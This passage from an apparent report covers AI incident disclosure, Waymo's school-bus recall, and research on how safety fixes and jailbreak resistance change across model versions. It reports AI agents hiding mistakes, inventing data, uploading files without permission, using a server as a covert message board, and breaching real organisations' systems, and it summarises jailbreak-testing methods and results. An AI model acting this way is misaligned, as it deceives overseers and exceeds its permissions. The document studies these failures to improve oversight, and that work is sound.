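The messages and internet access that staff noticed in late May would probably have qualified. If someone had flagged them on May 26 and reviewers had chosen the middle track, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by June 11, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Preparing it might also have alerted the leaders who did not know about the message board in July.

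The weak point is the longest track, which has the loosest deadline and is likely to cover the worst incidents, because those that harm another company will probably need a larger investigation. A long deadline can be justified, for example to give the other company time to repair its systems. But OpenAI decides which track applies, and Fortune quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as pointing out that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events.

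The six reports published with the framework include cases of models hiding mistakes, inventing missing data and uploading files without permission. One describes models using the software server as a message board during training. OpenAI says the six reports are not a complete list and do not indicate how often its models misbehave. The oldest dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

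OpenAI has also argued for binding rules. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, who called for national regulation based on what models can do. OpenAI has proposed requiring a safety case before each training run for a model at the limit of current capabilities. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

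To make a safety case for the internal model, OpenAI would have had to argue that agents in training could not reach the internet or contact one another. The observations from late May contradicted both claims, so a reviewer who knew about them could have refused to let training continue. Such a review would work only if developers updated the safety case during training and the reviewer received the information. On July 5, the leaders deciding how to respond still lacked information that their staff had recorded in June.

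### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. The public learned of the earliest problems after about three months, compared with ten days for the attack on Hugging Face.

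The order of events made it hard for OpenAI to learn from Anthropic. Anthropic's failures began first, but it disclosed them nine days after OpenAI had admitted its own. If Anthropic had discovered and published them in the spring, OpenAI would have had a concrete reason to check its own hacking tests before July. Anthropic may instead have learned from OpenAI, whose disclosure gave other developers a reason to search their old records, though the timing is only consistent with this and does not prove it.

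The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so publishing a description of OpenAI's first one in May could have been useful outside OpenAI too.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. According to The Decoder, the investigators would examine what drove the agents' behaviour and how it arose from their training. The July inquiry explained much of what drove the behaviour, but OpenAI's terms excluded the role of training.

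## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI decides for itself which incidents to publish and how long an investigation may take. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have less freedom, because they must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and file a recall when they find a safety defect. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, was subject to these rules when its taxis began passing stopped school buses in 2025. It identified a cause, updated every affected car and filed a recall, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

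### What a software recall involves

In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that a product has a safety defect and provides a remedy. If the fault is in the software, the remedy can be an update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. Waymo owns all the taxis in this case and had finished updating them about three weeks before it filed the recall.

The manufacturer has to file a Part 573 report, named after the relevant part of the federal regulations. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists the number of vehicles (3,067), the dates of the first faulty software release and the first repaired one, the defect, the danger, a chronology, and how the new software differs from the old. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

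The duty to report crashes is separate and narrower. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day. It filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The crash-reporting order doesn't cover near misses, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

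### How the failure came to light

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that it opened an investigation on October 17 with only that incident on file. The agency judged it very likely that there had been others. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

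The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. An assistant chief of the district's police said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo. The footage showed 19 violations between August 19 and November 14. Much of the evidence came from cameras outside the company, as it did when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights in 2016.

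Waymo's own monitoring had also detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on September 22 and then drove on. In October, the company's engineers investigated a rise in such events.

### The stated cause and the first fix

Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this problem until an August 20 software release, which changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September.

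A change to one part of Waymo's system exposed a fault in another, as xAI said had happened with Grok in July 2025. A test with a stopped bus could have caught the fault before release, but only if it ran long enough to show whether the car started moving again.

On October 30 Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17, along with other improvements to how the cars behave around buses. Waymo publicly described the testing only as "successful validation" and did not disclose the scenarios or the pass mark.

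The stated cause may not cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Some of the remaining violations may not have led to citations, or Waymo may have attributed them to another cause. Schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of those happened before August 20, the August release can't have caused them.

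### Violations before and after the update

Waymo told Austin ISD in a letter on November 5 that software updates were in place. On November 20, the district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five more violations had followed. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

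The second half of that complaint is better supported than the first. All five violations happened by November 14, but Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so those cars may still have had the old software. Later violations are much stronger evidence that the update did not solve the problem.

| Period | Software on Waymo's cars | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
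| August 19 to November 5, 2025 | Before the update | 14 |
| November 5 to 17 | Update reaching the fleet in stages | 5 |
| November 18 to mid-January 2026 | Update on every affected car | 4 or 5 |

The last row is uncertain because the reported totals differ. Education Week gives 23 violations by late January, while Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives 24. With either total, the rate seems to have fallen by about half, from 1.5 a week to somewhat less than one per week of term, which fits a partial repair better than a complete or useless one. But the numbers are small, and a change in how many Waymo cars were driving near Austin's buses could account for some of the difference.

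The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On November 24, Tanya Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had complied, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. But the company kept driving during school hours and, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database, did not explain why.

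Waymo was more cautious the following year, when some of its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo (2026) told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. It began to lift the restriction nine days after it started updating the software. In Austin it had relied on the software update alone, which left children exposed to any faults the update had missed.

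### Why the violations continued

The best-documented later case had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

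The November update could not have prevented this, because the car went ahead on a person's mistaken answer. Better software might still have helped by recognising the signals without a person's input, or by keeping the car stopped while the stop arms were out. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Other cases also fit the recall's description poorly. The recall describes cars that stop, or are stopping, and then set off too early. On December 19 a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). A violation on December 1 looks more like the recalled defect. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed (*US investigating Waymo after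 footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*).

So Waymo probably fixed one of several causes of the failure. By January it was working with the district to record how its cars respond to different patterns of bus lights. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses. More violations followed, and Waymo was still reviewing what it had learned.

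### Waymo's safety record as a defence

Waymo answered most criticism by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company also claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

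These crash statistics are relevant to whether Waymo's cars should be on the road. If they are right, replacing the cars with human drivers would probably injure more people. But they can't show whether Waymo fixed this fault. The company reported no collisions from it, so the statistics would have been just as good without the update.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, makes a related criticism of Waymo's statement that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance around school buses than that of human drivers. A hurried reader might take this to mean that Waymo's cars already do better, but the company did not write that.

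Waymo's cars may handle school buses better than human drivers do. Education Week reports Peña's later claim that they do, and that they meet school buses thousands of times a week. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass a little over 7,000 buses a year. But Fox 7 Austin reports that 98% of drivers the district cites are not cited again, whereas Waymo kept getting citations. That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. Even so, a company that can update every car at once should be better at not repeating a mistake.

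To judge the fix, one would need the number of illegal passings per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after each software change.

### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 6, 2026, almost a year after the company finished installing the update. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after installation was complete. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

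This is good evidence that the update did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem got worse. The August software was in use for at most three months, while the later period lasted nearly a year. As an invented example, if NHTSA had counted 30 incidents in the 12 weeks before the update and 50 in the 50 weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.

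Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, a change it made after the recall may have worked where the first update had not, but Waymo did not identify that change in its statement. Violations could also have continued without citations, because a district without cameras on its buses will catch few offenders.

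The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. In December 2026, more than a year after Waymo first told Austin that the updates were in place, it was still unresolved whether the fix was adequate.

### What the rules made visible

The public knows more about this failure than about any of the chatbot failures described earlier. Waymo had to disclose the specific defect, the remedy and the software releases involved, so outsiders can sort dated violations by version, as in the table above. Neither xAI nor the states suing it have published figures that would allow a similar analysis of Grok's image tool.

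NHTSA could also question Waymo's account. On December 3, it sent *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which demanded the exact software version in each incident, video, copies of all relevant tests, and every related design change since March 2020. NHTSA also asked what part remote assistance played. Six weeks later, a remote assistance agent's wrong answer sent a car past the bus in Austin. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day per violation. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had no such powers.

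These powers did not make Waymo find every cause before it declared the remedy complete. NHTSA got no warning from crash reports because there had been no crashes, and it took eleven months to open a formal review of the update. The recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, so it doesn't show how the sixth behaves around school buses. The two generations have shared at least one other fault, since a later recall over flooded roads covered both (Waymo, 2026).

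Much of the evidence is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents, and the number that came from Waymo, as confidential. The public copy of Waymo's answers about the Santa Monica crash has only blank space under some of NHTSA's questions. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That figure would allow a proper comparison of the rates before and after the update, but Waymo can ask the agency to keep it confidential too.

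## Why fixing one failure may not protect the next version

Waymo's update probably removed one reason its cars passed stopped school buses but left others. A fix can also work at first and then disappear when the developer changes the system again. Researchers studied both problems in 2026, though mostly with mathematics, simulated tasks and small models. None of the work below followed a large developer from a failed model to its successor.

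### Fixing one failure at a time

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that developers wait for failures and then repair them too narrowly. They count OpenAI's response to GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. They would prefer developers to identify the kind of situation behind each failure and repair how the system handles all situations of that kind.

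They compare the two approaches with a simple model. Suppose a system starts with M situations it can't handle. In each round, users run into one of them at random. If the system still can't handle it, the system fails and the developer attempts a repair, which works with probability p_R.

When r situations remain unfixed, the chance that a round brings up one of them is r/M, and the chance that a round brings one up and the developer fixes it is (r/M) × p_R. The average wait for the next fix is the reciprocal of that second chance, M/(r × p_R) rounds. Adding these waits from r = M down to r = 1 gives an average total of (M/p_R) × H_M rounds, where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M.

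Now suppose the situations fall into K equal groups, each with a shared cause, and the developer tries to fix a whole group whenever one of its members fails. Each attempt succeeds with probability p_P, which Chang and colleagues assume is lower than p_R because fixing a whole group is harder. Applying the same reasoning to groups instead of single situations gives a total of (K/p_P) × H_K rounds.

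The table shows an invented example with 1,000 situations in 50 groups. The backlog is the number of failures the developer has seen but not managed to fix.

| | One situation at a time | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate repairs needed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance that a repair works | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| H_M or H_K | 7.485 | 4.499 |
| Expected rounds until everything is fixed | 9,357 | 562 |
| Expected repair attempts | 1,250 | 125 |
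| Highest expected backlog | 82, around round 1,116 | 27, around round 120 |

Group repair is about 17 times faster, even though each attempt is half as likely to work. In this example, it would still be slightly faster even if only 2.5% of its attempts succeeded.

A developer who repairs one situation at a time spends most of the time waiting for rare failures to appear. Fixing the first 900 situations takes about 2,900 rounds, and fixing the last ten takes about 3,700. When only ten remain, at most one round in a hundred produces a failure, so the system looks nearly finished long before it is.

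The backlog grows while the developer discovers failures faster than it fixes them, then shrinks. Group repair has a slightly larger backlog until about round 150 because more of its attempts fail. After that, each success clears several known failures at once. Chang and colleagues point out that a backlog also creates work, since staff have to track every open failure and recheck it after each release.

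### Whether failures come in groups

These results depend on failures having shared causes that a developer can identify. Chang and colleagues, for example, describe a fatal crash in 2023 in which a car using automated driving hit a parked fire truck that had its lights on. They infer that the company patched this case, since they found no reports of later crashes into fire trucks. They write that the same system failed with a parked school bus in 2025, and conclude that the underlying problem of stopping for public service vehicles when pedestrians may be nearby remained unsolved.

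This illustration is weak. The patch is only a guess, and the headline of the article cited for the school bus describes a Tesla knocking down child-sized dummies, which suggests a staged test rather than a crash. The headlines are also about different Tesla products, Autopilot in 2023 and FSD (Full Self-Driving) in 2025. Waymo's record is better evidence that a repair can be too narrow.

Choosing the right group is also much easier in hindsight. In another example from the paper, a car fails to stop for a fire truck parked across a highway at night. This could be a failure to yield to public service vehicles, to take care near flashing lights, or to drive safely in poor visibility. The formula puts each failure in exactly one group, but a real developer would have to choose which of these to work on, or work on all three, before knowing what will fail next.

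Chang and colleagues suggest using language models to extract such factors from written requirements, such as driving handbooks, but they list this as an open problem and report no test of it. If the groups are chosen so badly that each contains only one failure, K equals M and the advantage disappears. A group can also turn out narrower than expected. In Anthropic's work on cheating, training changes nearly ended cheating on hack-prone tasks but not on impossible ones.

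In the model, every situation is also equally likely to come up. In practice, common failures appear early, and some rare ones may take far longer to appear than the formula predicts. Group repair should help, because a developer who finds a common failure can also fix a rare one with the same cause.

Another assumption is that a repair never undoes an earlier one. Chang and colleagues say that dropping this assumption would affect both approaches equally, but this seems doubtful. In the example, repairing one situation at a time takes ten times as many attempts as repairing groups, which gives more chances to undo an earlier repair, but each group repair probably changes more of the model.

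Finally, the formula counts rounds, not effort. If one attempt at a group repair took more than ten times as much work as a single patch, group repair would need more work in total, though it would still finish sooner. Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure needs a quick, targeted fix, and that patching may be enough when failures are few or have little in common. A developer can also patch the failure first and look for related ones afterwards.

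The calculation helps explain why similar failures keep appearing, but not why a failure returns after a successful repair, because repairs in this model are permanent.

### Failures that persisted in self-improving agents

In real systems, someone also has to put the repaired version into use. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose programs a language model repeatedly rewrote. They found that a system could keep running an unsafe program after tests had exposed the fault, even when a correct program was available.

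Each experiment began with a correct program that checked permission before a protected action. The four kinds of task were reading data in a user's session, writing files inside an allowed folder, using approved tools, and acting with a user's consent. Checks made the program less efficient, and in most experiments the language model's job was to make it more efficient while obeying the same rules. In each generation of the main experiments, the model proposed two new versions. Software tested these and the current version, then chose one of the three to run.

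The researchers recorded what each program actually did, so they could see any unauthorised action. They did not count a program as correct if it refused every request.

One way to save money was to store the fact that an action was permitted and reuse it until a version number changed. This passed all the tests. After four generations, the researchers introduced rules under which permission could lapse without that number changing. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions. The original programs stayed correct because they checked permission every time.

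Old test scores were one reason such failures persisted. Some self-improving systems keep an archive of past programs and choose the one with the best recorded score. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories using parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, choosing by old scores kept an unsafe program in place through the hundredth edit, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. In one case, a program from the third edit still ranked first on its score under the old rules, although it scored zero under the new ones.

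The researchers then updated the stored scores and feedback and let the search continue. The table shows the result after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests had not.

| 48 histories | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores kept | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
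| Scores refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores solved most of the problem, but a few programs still failed in situations that the tests did not cover. In a separate set of 72 histories, rechecking only the program that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs running, while rechecking the program that would run left none that failed the original tests.

Failures also persisted because, under the simplest rule, the system kept running the current program when both proposals failed, even though that program had failed too. The researchers gave 42 failed programs to GPT-5.6 Sol and to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both proposals failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching back to the original program restored safety in all of these cases, while keeping the current one restored it in none.

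A rollback may restore a version that is also faulty. After the rule change, 20 of the 72 programs that had most recently passed the old tests were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a "validated rollback", which restores a past program that passes the current tests, or pauses the agent if none does.

The version a model started from also affected whether the repair succeeded. Three other models tried to repair 42 failed programs over six generations. When they edited the failed version, 14 programs were still unsafe, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either version, so stronger models may benefit less from starting with the original.

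Optimisation still helped with these precautions in place. Across 288 starting setups, with the full tests run from the first generation, every final program was correct and running costs fell by 43.4% on average. With weaker early tests and no rollback, the saving was 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were correct. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which outweighs the savings if each version does little work before the next one replaces it.

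### How far a new program resembles a new model

Zhang and colleagues did not change the weights of the models that did the rewriting, only the programs, so the experiment is closest to changes in the software around a model. xAI's July 2025 failure involved such a change, a code update that brought back old instructions.

A program is also easier to repair than a model. Engineers can read the faulty line, correct it and restore an earlier copy exactly. Training changes many weights together, and nobody can identify the few that store a particular lesson. In the experiments, nearly every program also had a correct original version, and the tests were assumed to be accurate. AI developers usually have no earlier model known to be safe in every respect.

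Decisions about testing and release are more comparable. A developer that gives a model new tools without repeating its safety tests is relying on outdated scores. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra remained its latest released model. Shelving the newer model protects users only if GPT-6 Astra would do better on the same tests.

Some evidence also suggests that this pattern does not hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with customer service agents for airlines and shops, where the model could rewrite the agents' working notes and history. Over six generations, they found no clear increase in attempts to act without authorisation.

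### Turning incidents into rules

Another way to keep a lesson is to write it down outside the model. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built software that takes an agent through four stages whenever something goes wrong:

- **Detection:** After the agent uses a tool, it checks whether the result matches a written description of an incident.
- **Containment:** The agent stops the harm from continuing.
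- **Recovery:** It restores a safe state where possible, and the software ends the original task.
- **Eradication:** The agent writes a new rule, which the software uses to block similar plans in future tasks.

In one example, an agent in a simulated home pours coffee onto a television that is on. It turns the television off, cleans up the spill, and writes a rule to prevent similar accidents. The agent thus does much of what a company does in the incident cycle within a single task, but nobody outside the system reviews the new rule.

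The agents, all running on GPT-5, started with no rules for preventing incidents and added or refined rules whenever an incident occurred. Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of risky tasks three times to test whether the rules prevented repeats.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 (no rules) | Incidents, round 2 | Incidents, round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
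| Handles objects in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Incidents fell by about 90% between the first two rounds. Xiao and colleagues describe this as evidence that recurrence is much higher without the rules, but their only figures without rules come from the first round, and they did not later remove the rules to see whether incidents rose. A better control would have run the same tasks three times without rules. Still, chance is unlikely to explain falls as large as those of the first two agents.

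The agents faced the same tasks in every round, so the later rounds mainly show that they stopped repeating known incidents. But nine rules were enough for the coding agent's 54 incidents, or one for every six, so many of its failures probably shared causes, as Chang and colleagues assume. The browsing agent needed six rules for eight incidents, so there was little to gain from grouping them.

Written instructions for containment and recovery helped too. Without them, the share of incidents that the household agent corrected fell from 92.3% to 81.0%, and the browsing agent's share fell from 97.7% to 76.6%. The whole system made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer, though none of the 85 tested set off a false alarm.

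Like other fixes outside the weights, the rules should remain in place when the model changes, but they might no longer work. The agent judges whether a rule applies, so a new model could interpret the same rule differently. The rules also screen the agent's stated plan, so, like OpenAI's monitors, they depend on how much a model writes down. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5 throughout, so they did not test either possibility.

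### Whether later training erodes safety training

Developers often improve a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), each round of updating risks eroding the lessons that earlier rounds stored in the model's weights.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. Fraser and colleagues found the same in Mistral-7B, a small open model. This makes the problem hard to prevent by screening the data, since a filter for dangerous material will let harmless examples through.

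*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The rest of a refusal follows from its opening, so fine-tuning that changes the opening can remove the refusal. Another is that the changes made by safety training may sit in a small part of the weights. A third is "elasticity", a model's tendency to drift back towards what it learned in its much larger initial training.

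The order of training seems to affect how much of its safety a model keeps. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites Ung and colleagues, who found that a model lost more of its safety when it learned a new task after safety training than when it learned the task first. A developer that adds skills to a finished model may therefore need to repeat some of the safety training afterwards.

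More encouragingly, the survey describes work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that part of the apparent forgetting in fine-tuned models is recoverable. The model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task, and keeping the network's lowest layers fixed largely prevents this. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) claims in its subtitle that ordinary fine-tuning "forgets far less than you think". Both concern forgetting in general, so they don't settle how well safety training survives.

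Researchers are also working on ways to protect safety training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes methods that restrict later changes to the weights so that they interfere with it less. *SafeGene* (2026) proposes a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to different models. It reports that the adapter made attacks on fine-tuned models substantially less successful while preserving the models' accuracy on the new task. If this works on large models, developers could carry a safety repair from one model to another without repeating all the training.

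This kind of erosion could explain why GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's mental health tests, but OpenAI has not named a cause. Claude's record on hack-prone tasks suggests that a developer can prevent or offset such losses.

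## Tracking safety from one model version to the next

Further training can weaken a model's safety training, and a model trained from scratch may never have received an earlier fix. Detecting either problem requires running the same test on the old and new models. These tests measure safety properties, which are tendencies that make harm more or less likely, such as how often a model gives dangerous help. In several comparisons that researchers published in 2026, safety improved with some releases and declined with others, though part of the apparent change came from the tests themselves.

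### Four generations of Gemma

Anyone can download Google's Gemma models, so researchers can be certain which version they are testing. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 4, which Google released between 2024 and 2026. For each model, software searched for prompts that would draw out harmful answers, starting from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. A small language model judged each attempt and counted it as a success only if the Gemma model had not refused and the answer was harmful.

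The search involves chance, so Mitra ran it three times on each model, each time with a different seed (a number that sets the random choices). The table gives averages of these runs, except for the row on the original requests, which Mitra sent to each model once.

| Share of harmful answers | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the search, all subjects | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
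| After the search, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| After the search, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Original requests, no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worse than both its predecessor and its successor. Its best run (32.9%) was worse than the worst runs of Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%).

Three runs per model are too few to rule out chance by the usual standard, which is a probability below one in twenty. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest results in one group. Even if every run of one model scored higher than every run of the other, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Gemma 2's runs ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, so its average is only a rough estimate.

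Gemma 3's rise came from two subjects, cybercrime and misinformation, and the evidence for each has a weakness. On cybercrime, Gemma 2's three runs gave 11.1%, 50.0% and 80.6%, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. On misinformation, the runs gave similar results, but the judge is less reliable. When a larger model reviewed a sample of answers that the judge had labelled harmful, its verdicts matched the judge's on 18 of 21 cybercrime answers but only six of nine misinformation answers.

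Mitra suspects that adding image input caused the regression. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and the change may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best of all, so such a regression isn't inevitable. Mitra can't exclude other explanations, such as different training data or a more capable model that gave the search more to exploit. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion weights, so differences between generations may partly reflect size.

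Mitra also replayed the prompts found for each generation on the other three, much as a regression test does. On Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% of the prompts found for other generations produced harmful answers, while a fresh search reached 33.7%. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with Gemma 2's prompts would have seen the rate fall from 19.0% to below 7% and concluded that the new model was safer. Replaying known failures is still worthwhile, but a good regression test should also search for new examples of the same failure.

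### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence found a similar reversal in three of Anthropic's models. An attacking language model tried to get harmful help from each Claude model with 7,826 different requests, using several tries in one test and a single try in another. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

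| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, both tests | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Several tries | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Several tries, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single try, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

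Fable 5's rate of harmful replies was less than half of Opus 4.8's, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had three times Fable 5's rate. Part of Fable 5's good result came from returning nothing for 44% of the attempts, since an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had almost the same rate in the test with several tries. The difference remained in the single-try test, and Franco treats it as the main finding. The adjusted rates aren't a perfect comparison either, since each model left different attempts unanswered.

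Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, so a stronger attacker could explain some of the rise. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the rates about equally in both tests, whereas the gap between the two Fable models in the several-try test was "exactly zero" once empty replies were excluded. But the rates in the table are 9.74% and 12.07%, which weakens this argument. Franco acknowledges that rerunning the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

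The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the worst rate, at 9.91%, with Fable 5.1 just behind at 9.75%. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate would be 4.11% and Opus 4.8's would be 1.37%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, though it got worse on other subjects. In the test with several tries, the child safety rate fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Franco takes this as evidence that targeted repairs work, but does not show that Anthropic targeted child safety. A single average would hide the improvement, and a developer that tracked only child safety would have missed the decline elsewhere.

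### Wider comparisons

In an earlier study of 49 models, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that resistance to such attacks did not improve steadily with release date, and that it varied more among newer models than older ones. Some models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family did worse than the older Qwen2.5.

The trend is better for the security of code that models write. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models and followed seven model families through three successive releases each. Each model completed 119 programming tasks in five languages, 100 times per task. The task descriptions did not mention security. The researchers ran each of the 380,800 programs to check whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack.

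They measured the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and is secure. In an invented example, one model's code works 70% of the time and both works and is secure 50% of the time, and its successor reaches 85% and 65%. The successor writes secure code more often, but the gap is still 20 points, so a user who checks only whether the program runs is as likely as before to accept an insecure one.

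In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first models did. Every family also narrowed the gap by at least one measure, though none closed it. Google's newest flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not narrow it significantly when each model got only one attempt per task.

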